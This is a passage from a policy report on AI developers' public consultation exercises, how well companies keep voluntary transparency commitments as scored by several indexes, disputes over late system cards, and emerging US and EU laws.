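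In 2023, OpenAI announced ten $100,000 grants for outside teams to design and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and nearly 1,000 teams applied. It said at the start that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions. In August 2025 it followed with its own survey, in which about 1,000 people from different countries judged how models should respond to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages.

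Meta, working with Stanford University, held a forum in 2023 with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants answered a survey, read background material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and answered the survey again. This method takes more time than an ordinary poll, but it shows what people think once they have learned about a subject. For example, most participants accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations as long as users knew about it. It is hard to trace any particular change in Meta's products to the forum.

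For its most local consultation, OpenAI set up a commission in April 2025 to gather views on how its philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues", according to a statement by OpenAI's board. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) published its report in July, after three months of talks with more than 500 people and 100 organisations from fields such as labour, religion, health and civil rights. It believed the AI industry had never before visited local communities and invited "unfiltered ideas" in this way.

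The commission reached the kinds of groups that the OECD found companies were neglecting. But it asked them how AI could benefit their communities, much as Action 9 does, and the board had asked it to consider what OpenAI should fund. The commission says the organisations represent over 7 million Americans, but that figure is the size of their membership and gives little indication of how many members knew that anyone was speaking for them.

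Microsoft has mostly added academic partners. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company announces a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents. It also says it is "listening to teens seeking healthy AI interaction", which is closer to hearing from affected people.

### Why do the reports barely mention these exercises?

The 2023 exercises would have been good evidence of inclusion, and they ended long before the companies filed their first Hiroshima reports. OpenAI mentions its work only once, in an answer about sharing research on risk, where it says it studies "how AI can be governed to reflect democratic input" and links to the page on the grants. It does not mention the grants in its answers on working with stakeholders or community groups.

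In its answer on the UN's development goals, Anthropic mentions its training method, Constitutional AI, but not the version that the public helped to write. Meta did not file a report, so its forum is not covered.

The omission probably has more to do with the questionnaire than with modesty. An exercise in which 1,000 people write rules for a chatbot doesn't fit neatly under any of the inclusion questions in version 1.0, and version 2.0 has no obvious place for it either. The OECD could fix this by adding one question on whether a company has sought the public's views on how its systems should behave, whom it asked, and what it changed as a result.

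### Is consultation without power worth much?

Critics object that companies consult people without giving up any control. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil liberties group, has written a guide to involving civil society and affected communities in AI projects. ECNL says in *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* that the guide "moves beyond performative engagement", meaning consultation for show. ECNL argues that a company cannot properly identify or address harm to human rights without meaningful consultation with the people most affected.

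ECNL's revised guide, *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), covers a project from its first idea to its release and draws on two pilot studies. The academic paper *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a growing body of work in favour of involving stakeholders throughout development, but reports a gap between that guidance and what companies currently do.

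The public exercises are open to this criticism because in each case the company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. Anthropic's participants could propose that a chatbot be impartial, but nobody asked them whether landlords should be able to use it to screen tenants. On the five-degree scale, all of the exercises amount to consultation, though Anthropic's perhaps reached the fourth degree, helping to set priorities, for the one principle that the company adopted.

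Developers can reasonably reply that the company, not the 1,000 volunteers, is legally responsible for its product. It would also be strange for a sample of Americans to make binding rules for a model that people use in Kenya and Brazil. Random selection has an advantage over inviting organisations because it brings in people who belong to no group and would never answer a public consultation. The principle on disability shows that people can influence a product without having a vote.

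This reply justifies leaving the final decision with the company, but not leaving participants to guess what became of their advice. A developer could promise in advance to publish every recommendation and explain why it accepted or rejected each one. This would take little effort and would let outsiders judge whether the exercise had mattered. OpenAI came closest to this in 2025, when it published changes it had made to its Model Spec after the survey.

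A harder problem for developers is that a sample of the general public contains very few of the people whom a particular system harms. Suppose that one adult in 200 has lost a home because of a faulty screening tool. A random sample of 1,000 adults would include about five of them, and they would be asked about other matters, such as how polite a chatbot should be. A community of 60,000 in a country of 60 million would have, on average, one member in a sample of that size. A developer that wants to know why its model describes that community's language as dead will have to ask the community directly.

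## Do developers do what the codes ask?

Developers follow parts of the codes, and often publish too little for outsiders to judge whether they follow the rest. Several studies have compared companies' public documents with their promises, or with a list of what they ought to disclose. Nearly every company describes what its models can do, but far fewer publish test results that could embarrass them. None of the studies properly measures whether companies listen to the people their systems affect.

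### The White House promises

The most direct test is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight commitments that seven companies made at the White House in July 2023 and nine others joined later. The researchers split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from their wording. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

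The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had joined only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied these would have the model. The researchers write that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on this, but Palantir, one of the 11, has full marks in their table, so the true figure is ten or eleven.

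Companies did better on public reporting, the commitment closest to Action 3 of the Hiroshima Code. They averaged 64%, with scores ranging from 14% for Apple to 100% for Anthropic. The average combines seven indicators, which differ widely.

| What the company should report | Companies that did so, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
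| Risks to society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Listing a model's capabilities helps to sell it, and listing forbidden uses helps to protect the company if a customer misuses it. The last three items can damage sales, and most companies left them out. OpenAI ranked first overall but scored only 71% on public reporting because it missed the points on limitations and appropriate uses. Its card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar weakness.

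The indicator on adversarial testing (red-teaming) shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised to report the results of the tests they used to decide whether a model was fit for release, so Wang and colleagues gave the point only to companies that reported them. Amazon scored zero because it described internal and external red-teaming of its Nova models, by people and by software, but not what the testers found. Anthropic earned the point by publishing results in an addendum to its model card for Claude 3. This standard seems fair, because a firm that wants to build tenant-screening software on a model needs to know how often the attacks succeeded, not just that someone tried them.

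### What a zero means

A company scores zero when the researchers find no adequate public evidence, so one that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that companies promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. They still consider public evidence a reasonable test of such prominent promises. They add that at least one company earned each of the security indicators, so companies can evidently disclose some information about security without helping thieves.

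The low scores on weight security may therefore reflect secrecy more than poor security. The scores on public reporting don't have this problem, because a company that promised to publish test results and didn't has broken its promise, however good its private testing was.

Scores can also be too generous. Companies with no audio or image models received full marks for watermarking by default, which raised the average for that commitment to 92%. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%. Some promises were so vague that the researchers gave credit for almost any constructive step. Meta earned the point on protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

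### Has openness declined since then?

Two of the same researchers worked on a broader assessment a year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from the data behind a model to its use after release. (OpenAI's zero for data acquisition methods comes from this index.) The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Meta's roughly halved. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

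Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Only seven companies prepared their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers had to search for information on the other six. A company that prepares its own report has every reason to include anything that could earn it a point. But some of the fall also came from companies disclosing less. AI21, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

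The differences between topics are more informative than the trend, and they match the White House results. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed.

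Bias is one of the few subjects that Action 3 mentions by name, and developers seem to be reporting on it less. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) describes developers' own reporting on social effects as sparse and often superficial, and as declining over time on bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits test for bias more widely and more rigorously. Their tests help, but can't reveal where a developer got its data or how it treated the workers who labelled it.

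More recently, seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), after reading evidence on 37 indicators. For sharing information, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and Meta got a D+. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI) got a D or D−. The top three companies did better on sharing information than in any of the other five areas, which include risk assessment and preparation for extreme risks.

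These grades need some care because they measure more than disclosure. Companies get credit for submitting a Hiroshima report, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute campaigns on AI risk and can reasonably want companies to support that view, but a company could publish everything it knows and still disagree. The experts also chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

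Whether a company has signed a code is a poor predictor of its scores. Meta scored higher than Mistral AI on both indexes, although Mistral AI signed the EU's code in full and Meta refused to sign it.

Companies have made clearer progress in describing how people use their models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) draws on more than 150 documents about 13 providers and covers four practices: sharing information on usage, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users. It found that the leading companies had made "significant" progress on the first and "moderate" progress on the others. The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI, but little about how often it harms them. Companies report the child sexual abuse material they find, but the extent of most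 other misuse remains unknown.

The New Delhi commitments therefore call for the kind of information that leading companies were already becoming more willing to share. Companies have more reason to publish usage figures, which can make a product look popular, than figures on harm, which can be used against them in a lawsuit.

### Does anyone measure inclusion?

None of the four assessments measures whether a company consulted affected people before releasing a model. The table shows the closest measure in each.

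| Assessment | Companies | Method | Overall result | Closest measure of inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 53% on average | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 | 100 yes-or-no indicators | 41 out of 100 on average | Ways for users to give feedback |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | Grades from seven experts | C+ to F | Response to serious incidents |
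| Partnership on AI | 13 | Review of four practices | Moderate progress on most | Sharing of user feedback |

None of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Even a perfect score would have meant only that citizens were informed, which is the lowest degree of inclusion.

The Transparency Index goes slightly further. A company earns a point if it discloses how users can give feedback and summarises the main kinds it receives. The summary is useful because a complaints form alone doesn't show that anybody reads the complaints. But the requirement covers only users and leaves out other affected people, such as rejected rental applicants. Earlier editions also covered the reasons companies give for enforcing their usage policies and whether users can appeal. Wan and colleagues replaced those indicators with ones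 on how often companies enforce their policies and how the policies differ between regions. They kept a question on the pay, location and legal protection of the people who produce training data, which is useful to one group of affected people.

Partnership on AI found that providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security than on wider safety concerns. Action 2 of the Hiroshima Code, with its bounties and contests, has the same emphasis.

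Consultation would not be much harder to score than the rest. A researcher could check whether a company names any group of affected people it consulted before a release, and whether it describes what it changed as a result. OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec would earn at least partial credit, since the company published the changes, while a bug bounty would earn none. The assessors have probably left consultation out because they start from existing codes and companies' published documents, which contain little about it. A company can therefore improve its score on every one of these assessments without consulting anyone its systems affect.

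### Late and missing system cards

Average scores don't show how companies behave when they are in a hurry to release a model. On 25 March 2025 Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without a model card. Within days it was offering the model free to anyone. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a six-page card on 16 April and added more detail later.

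That August, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI testing institute, had examined the model.

Google's defence is stronger on the wording of the codes than on the substance. No code exempts experimental releases, and calling a model experimental does not make it safer for the millions of people who can use it. But the White House text, the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments set no date for publishing test results, so Google could correctly say that it had published a card before what it considered the real launch. Wan and colleagues, who scored Gemini 2.5, still did not include Google among the four companies that published their risk evaluations on release.

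OpenAI went further three weeks after Google's launch, when it released GPT-4.1 to software developers with no system card. It said GPT-4.1 didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The omission was probably consistent with OpenAI's White House promise, which covered only models more powerful than those already available. It is harder to reconcile with Action 3, since a model on which thousands of businesses may build their products is surely a "significant" release. In May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened a web page of safety scores for its models, which suggests it could have published more about GPT-4.1 in April without much difficulty.

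Both disputes were about when a release counts, which the codes leave each developer to decide.

### Why companies comply, or don't

Customer demand is one of the clearest reasons for developers to be open. The three companies at the top of the Transparency Index (IBM, the business-software firm Writer and AI21) all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks, and so wants to know about its data and faults. IBM even advertises its openness. People who use a model for personal tasks are unlikely to ask for a breakdown of its training data.

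The explanation has limits, since Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses but scored only 39. One company refused to take part in the index, saying this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms with business customers. Business customers can also get answers privately under a contract, without the public seeing them.

Governments are large customers too, and can ask for more than a private buyer would. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies buying language models to obtain documents such as model cards and usage policies, along with a way for users to give feedback. The purpose was to prevent ideological bias in the models, but the documents could help other readers if the sellers published them.

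Reputation seems to encourage companies to avoid the bottom of a ranking more than to reach the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the Transparency Index, and Wan and colleagues infer that big companies dislike a very low score but gain little from a very high one. This fits the White House study, in which the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places. Journalists and politicians also watch these six companies most closely.

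Scoring companies can lead them to disclose more. The White House study found almost nothing public on how most companies protect their model weights. After companies were asked about this for the Transparency Index, eight of the 13 had disclosed enough to earn the point, some for the first time. In the index's 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. This is good evidence for ranking the Hiroshima reports too. However, participation in the index then fell by half, which supports the warning that rankings drive companies away. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere were among those that declined to take part in 2025.

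Fear of lawsuits discourages disclosure. A company that publishes a list of its model's risks may be giving evidence to a customer who later sues. The danger is even clearer with training data: Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and other developers face similar cases. A developer's lawyers worry about telling novelists whether it used their books, because those who most want to know may sue.

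Competition adds to the pressure for secrecy, because a developer may regard its data and computing methods as its main advantage. It can also weaken safety promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. Voluntary codes are vulnerable to this because a company that keeps an expensive promise may lose business to one that never made it.

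Still, firms facing the same pressures make very different choices. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Mistral AI and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that how much a company prioritizes transparency matters more than outside pressure. Priorities explain part of the difference, but IBM also has less to lose by disclosing this information. It said one of its Granite models cost about $10 million, and it isn't competing to build the most powerful model in the world. A company that has spent billions on a model may have much more to lose from the same disclosures.

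Upcoming regulation has a more visible effect. Five of the nine companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, including Meta and xAI, published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* also suggest that companies tend to put off disclosures about social effects unless these help sell a product or satisfy a regulator. None of these incentives does much to help the people AI systems affect. A rejected rental applicant, for example, is neither the developer's customer nor its regulator, and she rarely has the evidence to sue it.

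### Which duties have become law?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns several voluntary duties into legal ones for developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, as companies promised in Seoul, and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially changed version, which settles the timing question raised by Google's card. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

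Unlike the Hiroshima Code, the law also addresses unexplained omissions. A company may remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Readers are therefore less likely to assume that a deliberate omission means the company found no problems.

SB 53 is much narrower than Action 3 in other respects. It concentrates on catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and does not require developers to report on bias, discrimination or privacy. A model that unfairly deprives 10,000 people of a home, one at a time, would probably fall outside its main provisions.

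New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Future of Life Institute also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the state measures that companies now have to consider.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and its penalties since August 2026. Much of what the EU's code describes is binding under the Act, including documentation for regulators and for firms that build on a model. The duty most useful to the public is to publish a summary of training data, which makes the weakest of the Hiroshima Code's transparency provisions a requirement. Wan and colleagues expect this duty to make companies more open about their data, although they note that the Act otherwise requires little public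 disclosure from model developers. The novelist may learn from a summary which large collections a developer used, but not whether they contained her books.

None of these laws requires a developer to consult affected people before releasing a general-purpose model. California comes closest to an inclusion duty. It requires each report on a new model to give people a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to answer them. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state.

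The EU's AI Act offers some individuals more recourse. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator, and people affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to an explanation from whoever used the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and public benefits but does not mention private renting. If a landlord rejected an applicant because of a model's assessment, the applicant's right to an explanation might depend on whether the assessment counted as a credit score.
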